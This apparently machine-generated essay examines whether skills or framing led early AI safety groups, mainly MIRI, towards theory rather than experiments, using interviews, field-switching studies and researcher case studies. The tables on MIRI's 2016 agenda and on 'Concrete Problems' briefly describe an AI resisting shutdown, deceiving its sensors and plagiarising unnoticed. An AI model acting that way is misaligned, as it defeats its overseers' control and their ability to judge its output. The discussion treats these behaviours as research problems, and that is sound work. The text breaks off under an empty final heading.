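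Practical experience mattered more to the question of transparency, or how easily people can see what an AI is doing and why. Amodei thought this question was central to the whole debate. Yudkowsky believed that researchers first found algorithms that performed well and tried to understand them afterwards, if that was easy. Steinhardt thought the two usually happened together, since people have to understand a system to some degree to debug it. Yudkowsky conceded that if Friendly AI proved much easier than he expected, easy transparency would be the reason. A colleague who debugged models every day could have given him useful evidence about transparency.

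Steinhardt did not think a lack of experience should disqualify anyone. He said it would be stupid to compare Yudkowsky with a machine learning researcher by asking each to implement an algorithm, because Yudkowsky had never spent time learning to do that. By the same reasoning, he thought MIRI shouldn't judge newcomers by the quality of their proposals in their first 100 hours.

### Steinhardt's advice in January 2014

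Steinhardt talked to Muehlhauser again on 21 January 2014. In the paraphrased record that MIRI (2014) published, Muehlhauser blamed much of his difficulty with AI researchers on inferential distance, the number of unfamiliar steps between what listeners already believe and the conclusion. For example, a researcher might say that AI was 300 years away without having thought much about the evidence. Steinhardt thought cultural distance and poor communication were perhaps bigger problems.

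Steinhardt would have started the case for AI safety from bad software. Autonomous systems were becoming more common and people relied on them more, so somebody had to prevent unacceptable errors. A researcher could accept this argument without believing in self-improving superintelligence. Steinhardt rejected some of the first claims he saw on MIRI's website but still thought the safety problem was really important. He also thought Yudkowsky's writing was good at winning people over to a particular view, which sceptical researchers didn't necessarily want.

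If he was right, MIRI's shortage of practitioners was partly due to how it presented itself. But he also doubted some of the research itself. He said he didn't know how to convince AI researchers that decision theory was relevant, because he didn't think it was likely to be.

Steinhardt's first suggestion to MIRI was to find ways of turning intuitively desirable behaviour into a formal specification that a program could provably satisfy. He said computer scientists were already fairly good at the proofs, but writing the right specification was much harder. He also recommended more flexible methods of verification and better tools for interpreting AI systems. He did not tell MIRI to start training models, and much of the work he proposed would have suited a mathematician. Muehlhauser shared his guess that program synthesis, in which software writes other programs to meet a specification, might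 be more useful than decision theory.

Muehlhauser also reported that MIRI had learned from its workshops that participants who treated the problems as interesting logic puzzles could work all day on material that looked relevant and contribute nothing to Friendly AI. People who kept asking how an AI would use the result had made by far the most progress. This is evidence that framing affected research even among people with the right mathematical skills, although MIRI was judging progress by its own standards.

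### Jeff Kaufman's interviews in 2017

Jeff Kaufman, a programmer who blogs as jefftk, spent most of July 2017 asking why people who worried about AI risk disagreed so much with mainstream machine learning researchers. His *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (Kaufman, 2017) summarises an interview with Amodei, then a research scientist at OpenAI. Amodei thought researchers had made great progress on systems that predict and act, but much less on giving them complex goals. He worried that people would still have little practice at this when general AI arrived.

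Amodei's group had been training systems from human judgements. People watched pairs of short video clips and chose the better one in each, and a model learned to predict their choices, so that the system could ask for help only when it was most uncertain. He wanted safety research to also be worthwhile as ordinary machine learning, because researchers would then find out whether their ideas worked.

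He had mentioned something similar in 2013, when he was still in biophysics. His list of ways to connect an AI to human values included having the AI explain its output and get people's feedback on whether the steps made sense. This was only one possibility on the list, but it suggests he was interested in human feedback before he joined the field. His later training gave him the means to test such ideas.

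Other people with relevant training disagreed with both MIRI and Amodei. In Kaufman's *Conversation with Michael Littman* (2017), Littman, a machine learning researcher and computer science professor at Brown, worried that the AI risk community was making consistent deductions that nobody tested in the world. If nobody could tell whether this was progress, he thought, it probably wasn't. He liked research on specifying goals and did some himself, but he didn't think it would help with long-term safety, because nobody yet knew what general AI would be like. When he tried to replicate deep learning results, he often found that they depended on getting many settings just right.

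Bryce Wiedenbeck, who taught AI at Swarthmore, held similar views. According to Kaufman's *Conversation with Bryce Wiedenbeck* (2017), he considered utility functions a poor description of how people behave. He thought the work on human feedback was good machine learning but very unlikely to make general AI safer, because he expected the systems that led to general AI to be very different from current ones.

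Technical training therefore doesn't explain why Amodei favoured safety experiments, since Littman and Wiedenbeck were also technically trained and saw little long-term value in such experiments. Kaufman (2017), in *Superintelligence Risk Project Update*, thought machine learning researchers doubted MIRI's approach mainly because they believed theory needed constant testing on real systems. People who favoured theory doubted the experimental approach mainly because they thought observation alone could not make an AI trustworthy. Karnofsky and Yudkowsky had taken much the same positions in 2013.

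Kaufman had also guessed that the main difference between researchers who wanted to work on AI risk and those who didn't was how far away they thought general AI was. A week later, in *Superintelligence Risk Project Update II*, Kaufman (2017) called that guess incorrect.

In the conclusion to his *Superintelligence Risk Project*, Kaufman (2017) thanked 15 people by name and several others who had spoken to him anonymously. At least six of the 15, including Steinhardt, Amodei and Victoria Krakovna, had worked on AI risk before 2017, so his contacts were not a random sample of researchers. He let everyone he interviewed decide whether he could publish their conversation. One interviewee went through a draft with him at length and then refused permission.

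## How skills shape research topics in other sciences

Psychologists, sociologists and economists have studied how scientists choose their topics in fields much larger than early AI risk research, and they give good reasons to think that skills influence the choice. But they mostly studied scientists who already had a field and had to decide whether to leave it, whereas MIRI could decide whom to hire.

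### Statistical tools as theories of mind

American experimental psychologists adopted new statistical methods in the 1940s and early 1950s. By 1955, more than 80% of the experimental articles in their leading journals used them. Psychologists then began to describe the mind as a statistician. Gigerenzer (1991) argues in *From Tools to Theories* that the methods suggested this theory. He thinks that scientists who use a tool every day start to see their subject in terms of it, and that their colleagues accept the resulting theory more readily if they use the same tool.

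One of his two main examples is how people detect a faint signal, such as a quiet tone. Since the early 19th century, psychologists had assumed that people hear a tone if its effect on the nervous system passes a fixed threshold. Around 1955, W. P. Tanner and others replaced the threshold with a hypothesis test designed by the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson. In the new theory, the mind receives a noisy input x and reports a tone if

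p(x | tone) / p(x | noise) > β

The left side compares how probable the input would be with and without a tone. β is a standard that the listener can raise or lower. If only mistakes are costly, the best choice is

β = (P(noise) × cost of a false alarm) / (P(tone) × cost of a miss)

A listener who expects few tones, or who particularly dislikes false alarms, should therefore demand stronger evidence.

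New data did not prompt this statistical theory. Tanner and his colleague John Swets admitted in 1954 that it seemed inconsistent with a lot of existing data, and they criticised the form of those data. Psychologists then began to count false alarms and misses separately, as in the theory. As far as Gigerenzer can tell, this had not been common practice.

His other example is Harold Kelley's 1967 theory that people explain events by unconsciously performing an analysis of variance, a method of testing whether differences between groups are larger than chance would produce. About 70% of experimental articles already used the method. Jean Piaget had distinguished 17 kinds of causality in children's thinking, but Kelley's followers concentrated on the one kind that analysis of variance could handle.

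The most persuasive evidence comes from people who had part of the idea too early. In 1927, L. L. Thurstone published a model of perception that was mathematically equivalent to the later theory of signal detection, but he never took the small step of imagining a mind that weighs the costs of its errors. Egon Brunswik did call the mind an intuitive statistician in the 1940s. His statistician calculated correlations, however, which were the favourite method of a rival group of psychologists, and experimenters generally rejected the analogy. Gigerenzer knows of only one case of each kind, and he applies his thesis only to a particular group of theories about thinking. He later included computers among the tools that psychologists turned into theories, in *How to Explain Behavior?*

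If something similar happened in early AI risk research, mathematicians and philosophers would have pictured a superintelligent machine as an ideal version of themselves, an agent that proves theorems and makes perfectly consistent decisions. MIRI's proof-seeking agents were close to this.

The order of events fits this explanation less well, because Yudkowsky chose his problem before he had learned the mathematics he thought it required. He can't have taken it from a habit of proving theorems. He knew probability better and may have taken his picture of an ideal reasoner from there. But economists and academic AI researchers already used similar ideal agents, and MIRI could have borrowed theirs.

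Machine learning practitioners could make the same mistake by too readily imagining every future AI as a larger version of the models they train. Adding some of them to MIRI would therefore have given it a second source of metaphors rather than an unbiased view.

### Doable problems in cancer research

Researchers also choose problems for more practical reasons. In *Constructing Doable Problems in Cancer Research* (1987), Joan Fujimura, a sociologist who studied cancer laboratories, argued that a problem is "doable" when work at three levels fits together. Someone must be able to carry out the experiment, the laboratory must have the people and equipment for it, and outsiders such as funders and other scientists must be willing to support it. Even a brilliant question is a poor choice for a laboratory that needs results if it fails at any of these levels.

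Fujimura (1988) then examined a combination of theory and techniques that worked at all three levels. According to the oncogene theory, some normal genes can turn into genes that cause cancer. Its proponents promoted it together with recombinant DNA techniques (ways of cutting and joining pieces of DNA) that researchers could use to test it. Funding agencies, suppliers and scientists from other lines of cancer research adopted the package. A laboratory that took it up got both a theory and a long list of experiments.

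Many of these scientists took up unfamiliar techniques, but they did so when the techniques were available in a convenient form and the rest of the field was interested in the results. MIRI had no comparable opportunity in 2013. A practitioner could have taught its staff to train neural networks, but there was no agreed list of experiments on those networks from which they could have learned much about superintelligence.

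By Fujimura's account, a few mathematicians and philosophers who were worried about AI would choose the parts of the problem that they could work on at a whiteboard with a small budget, and that would interest donors and potential recruits. MIRI's work on the Löbian obstacle fits this description very well.

Doability includes much more than skill. A group whose members all know how to run an experiment may still avoid it because they can't afford the computers. How a group frames its subject also affects which problems it considers. MIRI could have drawn its list of open problems from its view of the danger, and its researchers could then have chosen among them based on their skills.

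### When Soviet mathematicians arrived

The collapse of the Soviet Union gave economists an unusually good opportunity to study how mathematicians change topics. More than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians, about a tenth of the total, left after 1992, and around a third of them eventually settled in the United States. Their specialities differed from those of American mathematicians. Differential equations, for example, accounted for almost 18% of Soviet papers in the late 1980s but only about 5% of American ones. How much new competition American mathematicians suddenly faced therefore depended on their field.

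Borjas and Doran (2015), in *Cognitive Mobility*, compared these two groups using a database of 711,497 papers by 78,684 American mathematicians. The database sorted the papers into 73 fields. Borjas and Doran called the ten fields with the most Soviet papers "Soviet-style" and classified everyone who had started publishing before 1992 by the field of their first paper.

In the 1980s, Americans who had started in Soviet-style fields had a 30–35% chance of writing any given later paper outside them. By 2005 this had risen to about 50%. Americans who had started in other fields kept writing roughly 20% of their papers in Soviet-style ones. After adjusting for experience and for fixed differences between individuals and years, Borjas and Doran found a relative increase of about 12 percentage points in moves out of Soviet-style fields after the arrivals.

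The arrivals probably caused only part of this increase. Mathematicians in the rest of the world, which received fewer émigrés for its size, also moved away from these fields. The increase in the United States was only about 3 points larger. Assuming that new ideas affected every country equally, Borjas and Doran attribute about 7.5 points to the arrivals.

They describe the decision to move with a simple model. Suppose a mathematician works in the field where he is most productive. The newcomers change his productivity there by γ, which is positive if he learns from them and negative if they mainly compete with him. Moving costs C, which includes the time he needs to learn new techniques and find new collaborators. He will leave only if

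γ < −C

Small losses therefore aren't enough to make anyone change fields. The most productive mathematicians in Soviet-style fields, roughly the top 1%, hardly moved. Borjas and Doran think this is because they learned more from the newcomers than the others did.

The database also gives some idea of how long it takes to change fields. Mathematicians usually published again after about a year. For those who had started in a Soviet-style field, the gap before their first paper in any other field averaged 2.3 years before 1992 and 5.1 years afterwards. They may have needed the extra time to learn new techniques. But some may have changed fields because they were already struggling to publish, and Borjas and Doran can't tell whether the struggle or the change came first.

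These results suggest that mathematicians worried about AI would choose a nearby branch of mathematics, such as logic, and stay there unless their work became much less rewarding. Moving into machine learning would presumably be harder for them than any move in the study, because every mathematician studied could keep proving theorems. The study did not cover philosophers, who might find changing fields much easier or harder.

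### What it costs to redirect a scientist

In *Scientist led or mission oriented*, Kyle Myers (2019), an economist at Harvard Business School, tried to estimate how much money it would take to get biomedical researchers to change direction. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) sometimes sets aside $2–3 million for projects on a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. Myers measured how similar each call for proposals was to a scientist's earlier publications and looked at who applied. If scientists pass up a large grant on an unfamiliar topic but apply for a smaller one on a familiar topic, he can infer from their choices how much they would want in exchange for switching.

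He estimated that a scientist would expect about $4 million to change their research by 30%, a common amount of change in his data. None of NIH's usual grants is that large. According to an abstract of his working paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), a change of one standard deviation, which he considered small in practice, took four times as much funding, or an extra $1 million a year.

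Similarity mattered far more than money. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that the effect of similarity on a scientist's decision to apply was about 100 times larger at the top percentile than at the 80th. Myers also compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of NIH's budget. The winners published more and moved closer to the topic of the call, but both effects faded after four to five years.

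If a group of mathematicians and philosophers responded to funding as biomedical researchers do, few established members would take up experiments unless someone paid them a great deal, and some would return to their old topics when the money ran out. Four million dollars was more than twice MIRI's entire budget in 2016. The comparison with biomedicine exaggerates the difficulty, because biomedical grants pay for whole laboratories and a mathematician needs little more than a computer and some time to train a small model.

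There is also a more basic problem with using these prices as evidence about skills. The estimated price would be high whether scientists refused to change topics because the new techniques were hard to learn or because the new topic seemed like a waste of time. Likewise, a MIRI researcher who turned down a generous grant for machine learning experiments might have lacked the skills or thought the experiments were pointless. The Soviet case is better in this respect, because the émigrés increased competition in some fields without giving Americans an obvious reason to change their minds about which problems were important.

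Larger surveys of scientists' careers are consistent with Myers. *Analysis shows that scientists change their research interest* (RPI, 2017) reports that few scientists move away from their original focus, and that those who do tend to move gradually and keep some favourite topics. Undark (2025) describes an analysis of about 30 million papers and patents from 1970 to 2020, in which work further from an author's established area had systematically less impact, a penalty that has grown over time. The analysis measured impact partly by citations from other researchers, so part of the penalty may come from lacking a reputation in the new area rather than from doing worse research. A mathematician deciding whether to change fields would have reason to worry about both.

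### Physicists who became biologists

Some scientists willingly retrain to work on a new topic. Several founders of molecular biology, for example, had trained as physicists. Max Delbrück, a theoretical physicist, heard Niels Bohr speculate in 1932 that biology might require new principles, as atomic physics had. Delbrück hoped to find them and learned to work with bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. In 1945 he started a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor in New York to teach the methods to other scientists. Seymour Benzer, a physicist who worked on semiconductors, read Erwin Schrödinger's *What Is Life?* and took the course in 1948. Francis Crick, who had also studied physics, moved to biology at about the same time.

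Delbrück had a view of the problem first and acquired the skills because of it, as the framing explanation requires, but he also kept using his old skills. In 1943, he and the microbiologist Salvador Luria asked whether bacteria become resistant to a virus through contact with it or through chance mutations that happened beforehand. They grew many separate cultures, added the virus and counted the survivors in each. If contact causes resistance, every bacterium has the same small chance of surviving, and the variance of the counts across cultures should be about equal to their mean. If the mutations happen earlier, a culture with an early mutant will contain many of its resistant descendants, so the variance should be much larger than the mean, as Luria and Delbrück found.

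Delbrück had worked out the mathematics for this test, and he had chosen viruses because they were about the simplest living things he could study. A mathematician who followed his example would first decide that neural networks were the right thing to study and then learn to train them, probably starting with networks small enough to analyse mathematically.

Historical accounts cover the physicists who succeeded in biology far more than those who considered moving and stayed in physics. These cases therefore show that a strong interest in a problem can outweigh the effort of retraining, but not how often it does. Delbrück's successors could also learn the basic methods in a few weeks. The same was becoming true of machine learning by 2012, when anyone could take Hinton's online course, so the difficulty of learning the basics is a weak explanation for why MIRI's staff did not try more experiments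 in the following years.

### Recruits and established scientists

The studies of researchers changing topics fit early AI risk research badly in one important respect, because MIRI and FHI recruited from scratch. A university department that wants a new kind of research may have to persuade tenured professors to change, but MIRI could hire a person who already had the right skills. The difficulty of retraining helps to explain why a mathematician on MIRI's staff kept proving theorems, but not why MIRI kept hiring mathematicians.

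Borjas and Doran also looked at newcomers to mathematics, who are a better comparison. The share of American mathematicians' first papers that were in Soviet-style fields fell from 32% before 1992 to 25% afterwards. Newcomers had no earlier field to leave, so, as Borjas and Doran point out, the difficulty of switching fields didn't affect their choice. They could choose a field because it looked promising, much as a student newly worried about AI could choose between logic and deep learning.

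Few of MIRI's recruits were so free. Scott Garrabrant, for instance, came from combinatorics, so he would have had to change his topic in any case, but he could keep writing proofs. Moving to MIRI's proof-heavy agenda was therefore easier for him than it would have been for someone from a deep learning laboratory. The difficulty of changing skills could thus have influenced who applied, even though MIRI never had to retrain anyone.

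Research on AI safety's culture supports this emphasis on recruitment. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examined online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. They argue that the community's efforts to attract people and its ways of producing knowledge reinforce each other. If they are right, newcomers bring methods from university but also learn from the community which questions matter and what counts as a good answer, so a study that records only their degrees will miss part of their training.

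By the time Ahmed and her colleagues described the field, it was much larger and richer than in 2013, and many of its members worked on trained models. A community can evidently change its technical methods while still recruiting through the same kinds of forums, which makes it harder to attribute MIRI's preference for proofs to online recruitment alone.

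## Researchers and teams whose skills or beliefs changed

When early AI risk researchers changed direction, they usually formed a view of the problem before they acquired the skills for it, although their earlier training still somewhat influenced what they chose to work on. MIRI's 2016 agenda on machine learning is the most useful example, because MIRI took up a new subject with largely the same people. A machine learning practitioner led the work, but most of it was still theory.

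A natural experiment is an event that happens to alter one factor while others stay fixed. Changes in the skills or beliefs of researchers and teams are poor natural experiments, because people who change jobs also get new colleagues, and because few records exist of people who considered a change and decided against it. The table lists the clearest cases.

| Case | What changed | What stayed the same | Work that followed |
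| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nate Soares, 2013–14 | Learned logic and left Google for MIRI | His concern about AI | Theory |
| Paul Christiano, 2013–17 | His approach, then his experience with models | His concern about AI | Essays on human oversight, then experiments |
| Dario Amodei, 2013–17 | Moved from biophysics to machine learning | His doubts about MIRI's approach | A research agenda, then experiments |
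| Jessica Taylor, 2015–17 | Joined MIRI | Her training in machine learning | Mostly theory |
| Jan Leike, 2016–17 | Joined DeepMind | His training in theory | Experiments |
| MIRI, 2016–17 | Took up machine learning as a subject | Most of its staff | Mostly theory |
| MIRI, 2017–18 | Hired software engineers | Its view that theory was missing | Mostly unpublished software experiments |

### Nate Soares leaves Google

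In 2013 Soares was a software engineer at Google in Seattle. He was already worried about AI when he began working through textbooks from MIRI's course list and reviewing them on LessWrong. MIRI made him a research associate and then hired him full-time in 2014. In about a year he wrote twelve papers, nine of them as main author, and compiled MIRI's research agenda and study guide.

Soares learned set theory and model theory rather than looking for a way to use his programming, which doesn't fit the idea that people simply work on problems they already know how to attack. MIRI had no programming work for him, but he could have tried to retrain at Google, one of the best companies in the world for learning about neural networks. Daniel Dewey, another Google engineer who moved into AI risk, had published a theoretical paper in 2011 on ideal agents that learn what to value.

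However, both men joined institutes that did theory, so their careers show only what happened to engineers who liked that kind of work. An engineer who shared their fears but disliked proofs would have had little reason to apply, and would be missing from the table.

### Paul Christiano turns to human judgement

Christiano had the mathematical skills MIRI wanted, and in 2013 he was still developing an idea about probability and logic from one of its workshops. By 2015 he was publishing essays about a different approach. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) cites several of them, including his argument for "approval-directed agents", which take whatever action a person would rate most highly after thinking it over. Nobody has to write down everything that people value, because the agent relies on the person's judgement of each action.

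Christiano was then a doctoral student in theoretical computer science. By October 2016 he had joined OpenAI, where he worked on the experiment that Amodei described to Kaufman, in which a model learned from people's choices between pairs of video clips. Christiano is the first author of the 2017 paper about it. He had written about learning from human judgement roughly two years before he published an experiment on it, so his view of the problem seems to have changed before his skills did.

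When MIRI (2016) answered questions from the public that October, Soares said that he and Christiano disagreed about how hard it would be to align an AI without a correct account of how it does its abstract reasoning. Both thought this disagreement was one of the main reasons they worked on different projects. Christiano could do MIRI's kind of mathematics, so a lack of skill can't explain why he turned to other work.

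His training may still have influenced what he turned to. Theoretical computer scientists study how a weak checker can verify the claims of a much more powerful prover, and supervising an AI smarter than oneself is a similar problem. The essays were also theoretical, and he started publishing experiments only after he had colleagues who trained models professionally. The dates also can't show that he ever fully shared MIRI's framing, since he may have worked on logic mainly because he found it interesting.

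### Dario Amodei moves into machine learning

In *Transcript* (Conn, 2016), Amodei describes how he became interested in safety. While working on speech recognition at Baidu and then at Google, he noticed that neural networks could be very accurate and still brittle. A system trained on clear recordings of Americans without strong accents would do very well on similar speech but terribly on accented or noisy speech. At Google, a photo classifier labelled Black people as gorillas. He then became interested in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by acting and receiving rewards, and thought that more could go wrong once such systems controlled physical things.

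Amodei had argued with Yudkowsky about superintelligence in October 2013, when he was still a biophysicist, although this interview alone suggests that experience with models made him worry about AI. He may have meant only that machine learning gave him a practical interest in safety, or he may have chosen the explanation that would best persuade other researchers. He did tell his interviewers that he had known Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's work for a while. Without the transcript of the 2013 meeting, his case would look like good evidence for the wrong order of events, and most other researchers' memories can't be checked against such a record.

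His doubts about MIRI's approach also came before his retraining. Machine learning gave him examples, methods and co-authors. In "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", he and his colleagues sorted accidents by where in the design process something goes wrong:

- The designers give the system the wrong objective. A cleaning robot that gets points only for moving a box may knock over a vase on the way, and one that gets points for seeing no dirt may close its eyes.
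- The objective is right but expensive to check. A robot can't ask its owner about every object before throwing it away, so it has to guess from a few answers.
- The system causes harm because it hasn't learned enough, either while it is still exploring or when it meets conditions unlike those in its training.

Amodei found the writing of Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought-provoking, but he believed that researchers should for now stick to the kinds of system people were already building. The paper reviewed existing work, proposed an agenda and suggested experiments that others could run, but contained none of its own. By 2017, Amodei was helping to run one himself.

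### MIRI's machine learning agenda

MIRI (2016) announced a new programme in May, a month before "Concrete Problems" came out, to study what would happen if methods similar to current machine learning led to general AI. It published the full agenda in July. Three researchers, half of its team, would spend most of their time on this work for at least a year: Patrick LaVictoire, Andrew Critch and Taylor, who led the programme.

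Part of the reason was caution. MIRI described the agenda as a response to a fairly pessimistic scenario, in which little time was left before general AI and systems would not be much more principled than those of 2016. In a talk MIRI published on the agenda, Taylor named three assumptions: future AI would resemble more powerful versions of current systems, it would arrive within perhaps a couple of decades, and building AI for particular large tasks, such as curing cancer, was a good idea. She wasn't confident that all three were true, but thought they deserved about as much attention as the most likely alternatives.

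The agenda covered eight problems.

| Problem | What could go wrong | What the researchers wanted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inductive ambiguity identification | A classifier has seen tanks only on cloudy days, and learns to look for clouds | It notices that a tank in sunshine is ambiguous and asks a person |
| Robust human imitation | An imitator copies only those parts of human behaviour that a second program can check | Reliable imitation, even on complex tasks |
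| Informed oversight | A system plagiarises a story, and the person who grades it can't tell | A report with each story that helps the person judge it |
| Generalizable environmental goals | A system shows its camera a picture of a sandwich | Goals about the world instead of sensor readings |
| Conservative concepts | A system makes tiny screwdrivers because they are cheaper | Ordinary examples without strange edge cases |
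| Impact measures | A system takes materials from nearby houses to build a new one | A penalty for side effects that still allows the intended ones |
| Mild optimization | A system uses every resource it can get to be sure it has made 1,000 paperclips | A system that does not try harder than it needs to |
| Averting instrumental incentives | A system stops people from switching it off so that it can finish its task | No incentive to cause or prevent its own shutdown |

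Several of these overlap with Amodei's list. For example, MIRI saw a rough similarity between impact measures and Amodei's problem of avoiding negative side effects, and between informed oversight and his question about expensive checks. The lists were not independent, because Christiano contributed many of MIRI's initial ideas and was also one of Amodei's co-authors. MIRI's researchers had also discussed their plans with Amodei, Steinhardt and Chris Olah, the other main author of "Concrete Problems".

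The two groups differed more in what they proposed to do next. Amodei's team, which included several people who trained neural networks professionally, looked for problems that current methods could already address. Taylor and her co-authors spent more of their paper on new directions, and they wanted guarantees strong enough for systems far more capable than any in 2016, such as a guarantee that a system would eventually make no significant mistakes. They rejected a standard method whose predictions include the right answer 95% of the time, because even one error could be disastrous. Running a model on test data can't establish such a guarantee, so they had reason to turn to proofs whatever their backgrounds.

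Taylor was the only clear practitioner among the four authors. The training of the other three, LaVictoire, Critch and Yudkowsky, would have pushed them the same way, so the difference between the two papers fits either explanation.

### Machine learning on a whiteboard

Taylor's main example in her talk was the problem of ambiguous data. She began with a method called "Knows What It Knows" learning, in which the learner starts with a set of possible models. It answers a question only if all the remaining models give the same answer, and otherwise refers the question to a person.

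In the simplest case, the learner starts with N models, one of which is correct, and people always give the right yes-or-no answer. The learner asks for help only when its models disagree, so each answer rules out at least one model. It asks at most N − 1 questions and never gives a wrong answer. Taylor's version is harder because its answers are probabilities and a single human answer is only noisy evidence.

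The method has two weaknesses that matter for advanced AI. It works efficiently only for simple sets of models, which don't include neural networks. It also assumes that one of the models is right, which is almost certainly false because the real world is more complicated than any model a machine can hold.

Taylor was trying a different assumption. Let P(f) be the probability that an ideally informed reasoner would give to some pattern f in the world, and let Q(f) be the probability the AI gives it. She assumed that, for every pattern,

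Q(f) ≥ P(f)/k

where k is a fixed number. The AI can be wrong, but it never underrates a possibility by more than a factor of k. If the AI thinks an action has a probability q of causing a catastrophe, then the probability by the better standard is at most kq. With k = 1,000, an AI that accepts only risks below one in a million by its own estimate will keep the real risk of each action below one in a thousand. She reported that early results were promising for some kinds of learning, though the work was not finished.

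Her earlier proposal for mild optimization depends on a similar inequality. An AI could rank its possible actions and choose at random from the best 1%, instead of always choosing the best one. This makes any one action at most 100 times as likely as it would be under a random choice from all the actions, so the expected harm is at most 100 times that of a random action. The method is useful only if random actions are safe enough, and someone still has to decide which actions to include and how likely each would be under random choice.

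The work on goals about the world came closer to something people could program. Suppose the AI summarises any state of the world s as a short list of numbers φ(s), and a person shows it a state g in which there is certainly a sandwich in the room. The AI then tries to maximise

U(s) = −‖φ(s) − φ(g)‖

which is highest when the two summaries are identical. A photograph of a sandwich might fool the camera, but if φ has to help predict future observations, the AI should distinguish the two, because moving the camera would expose the photograph.

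Taylor and her co-authors then considered an AI that connects its sensors to a simulated world in which every future observation would be consistent with a real sandwich. They suggested requiring φ, the AI's summary of a state, to change slowly. Just before the AI enters the simulation, it could still look around and find no sandwich, so its summary of that state should be far from φ(g) and could not jump to φ(g) a moment later. They said this idea needed theoretical and empirical study.

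They also suggested other practical work, such as building video games with glitches that a clever player could exploit, to test whether a system was pursuing its goal too aggressively. MIRI also contributed some environments to OpenAI Gym, a collection of tasks for testing reinforcement learning systems. But MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) reports no experiments on any of the eight problems. The machine learning practitioner who led this machine learning programme had produced mainly definitions, inequalities and arguments.

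### How MIRI divided the work

By August 2016, MIRI had often assigned people to the two agendas without regard to their training. According to MIRI (2016), Taylor's group consisted of Taylor, LaVictoire, Critch, Stuart Armstrong of FHI and Ryan Carey. Three of the five had doctorates in mathematics. MIRI described Carey as a data scientist, and he worked with Taylor on mathematical problems about learners that must avoid catastrophes. Abram Demski, an AI researcher who was finishing his doctorate, joined the agent foundations group.

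MIRI researchers' topics evidently did not simply follow from their degrees. If skills had determined these assignments, the mathematicians would probably have stayed with logic and Demski would have joined Taylor. MIRI was small, so personal interests or the need to fill a gap may explain some of the choices.

Taylor's own explanation suggests that her background played a larger part. In the October question session, she said she would have a lot of difficulty thinking about alignment without considering how people might train learning systems through feedback. She also found such systems easy to think about because they were concrete. A logician would be less likely to say this, and her account fits Soares's view that the agenda came from hiring new researchers.

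When asked what made an ideal MIRI researcher, Taylor described someone who could take a difficult philosophical problem, break off a part and formalise it mathematically. She said that MIRI mostly asked how to achieve some result if one already had a very powerful AI, and focused less on building a practical system. Her experience seems to have influenced which problems she chose, but she largely shared MIRI's idea of what a solution should look like.

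In the spring of 2017 she was working with Scott Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat on Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that considers every program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. They worried that some of these programs might contain agents with their own goals that could influence the predictions. No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, so this work was far from what a machine learning practitioner usually does.

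### Why the agenda shrank

By Soares's estimates, the new agenda started badly. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) scores each area of research from 1, for limited progress, to 5, for sizable progress. Most of the machine learning work belonged to two areas, one on giving systems the right goals and one on keeping them safe when those goals contain mistakes. Soares had predicted a 3 for both in 2016, but gave them a 2 and a 1. Logical uncertainty got a 5, largely because of a result by Garrabrant. For 2017, Soares predicted a 1 in both machine learning areas.

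Taylor and LaVictoire left before the end of July. MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) reports that research priorities had "shifted somewhat" because they had left and MIRI had gained four full-time researchers, Demski, Eisenstat, Marcello Herreshoff and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. The previous autumn, MIRI had hoped to hire for the machine learning side after recruiting Demski and one other person, but none of the four was an obvious replacement for Taylor. In its review of the year, MIRI said it had reduced its work on the agenda because the problems seemed "less obviously tractable" than the other problems it worked on.

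Slow progress and the departure of researchers both plausibly explain why most of MIRI's work on its machine learning agenda ended. MIRI expected to spend about $2.25 million in 2017 and spent just under $2.1 million. The biggest reason for the difference was that the researchers on the agenda had left for other projects, on good terms. So in the spring, when Soares already expected little progress, MIRI was still planning to pay them for the rest of the year. Their departure probably ended most of the work sooner than slow progress alone would have.

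Changes in MIRI's beliefs about future AI can't explain the decline of Taylor's agenda, because on their own they should have led MIRI to expand it. In the same spring update, MIRI's staff put more weight on general AI arriving before 2035 and on its resembling current machine learning systems, which were two of the agenda's three assumptions.

The decline gives some support to the skills explanation. Only one of the agenda's four authors was clearly a practitioner, and most of the work stopped after she left. MIRI also had many more ideas for making progress in logic, where it had years of practice. But the lack of progress may have had nothing to do with MIRI's skills. The problems were hard, the group had existed for only about a year, and Soares was judging its results as someone who thought theory came first.

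MIRI kept looking for people with practical skills. In December, MIRI (2017) introduced two of its first software engineers. Jesse Liptrap had a doctorate in mathematics and had spent four years working on Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of facts. Nick Tarleton had been the lead architect at a search company. MIRI had particularly wanted machine learning experience, but did not mention that either of them had any.

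MIRI kept the same framing as it added new skills, describing its software experiments as a new way to attack the same sort of problem as before (MIRI, 2018).

### Colleagues and equipment

Leike's career suggests that a researcher's style can change with his employer even if his training and outlook change little. His doctorate consisted mainly of theorems, and in 2016 he wrote a theoretical paper with Taylor and Benja Fallenstein about how agents can learn to predict one another. MIRI (2017) announced the following February that Leike, by then at DeepMind, had become one of its research advisors, so he had presumably not turned against its approach. Later that year he co-authored the paper on the video-clip experiment with Christiano, Amodei and Shane Legg, whose doctorate was also theoretical.

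DeepMind and OpenAI could supply powerful computers, working code and people who knew why a model was failing to train. Christiano gained similar advantages when he joined OpenAI, so it is hard to say how much of his move to experiments came from what he learned and how much from the help he had. Researchers also choose their employers, and someone who expects to learn a lot from experiments is more likely to join a laboratory that runs them.

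When Taylor and Leike wrote their paper together, Taylor had more practical experience of machine learning. A year later, contrary to what one would expect from their training, Leike was publishing experiments on neural networks and Taylor had spent the spring on Solomonoff induction.

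## The skill mix after 2017 as a comparison

By 2025 roughly 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety. Most of them studied trained models, and only about one in fifty worked mainly on theory. The field gained machine learning practitioners and began to run experiments over the same years, as the skills explanation predicts. But it also gained capable models to study, a lot of money and different beliefs about how advanced AI would work, and any of these could have changed its research style.

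### What 600 researchers work on

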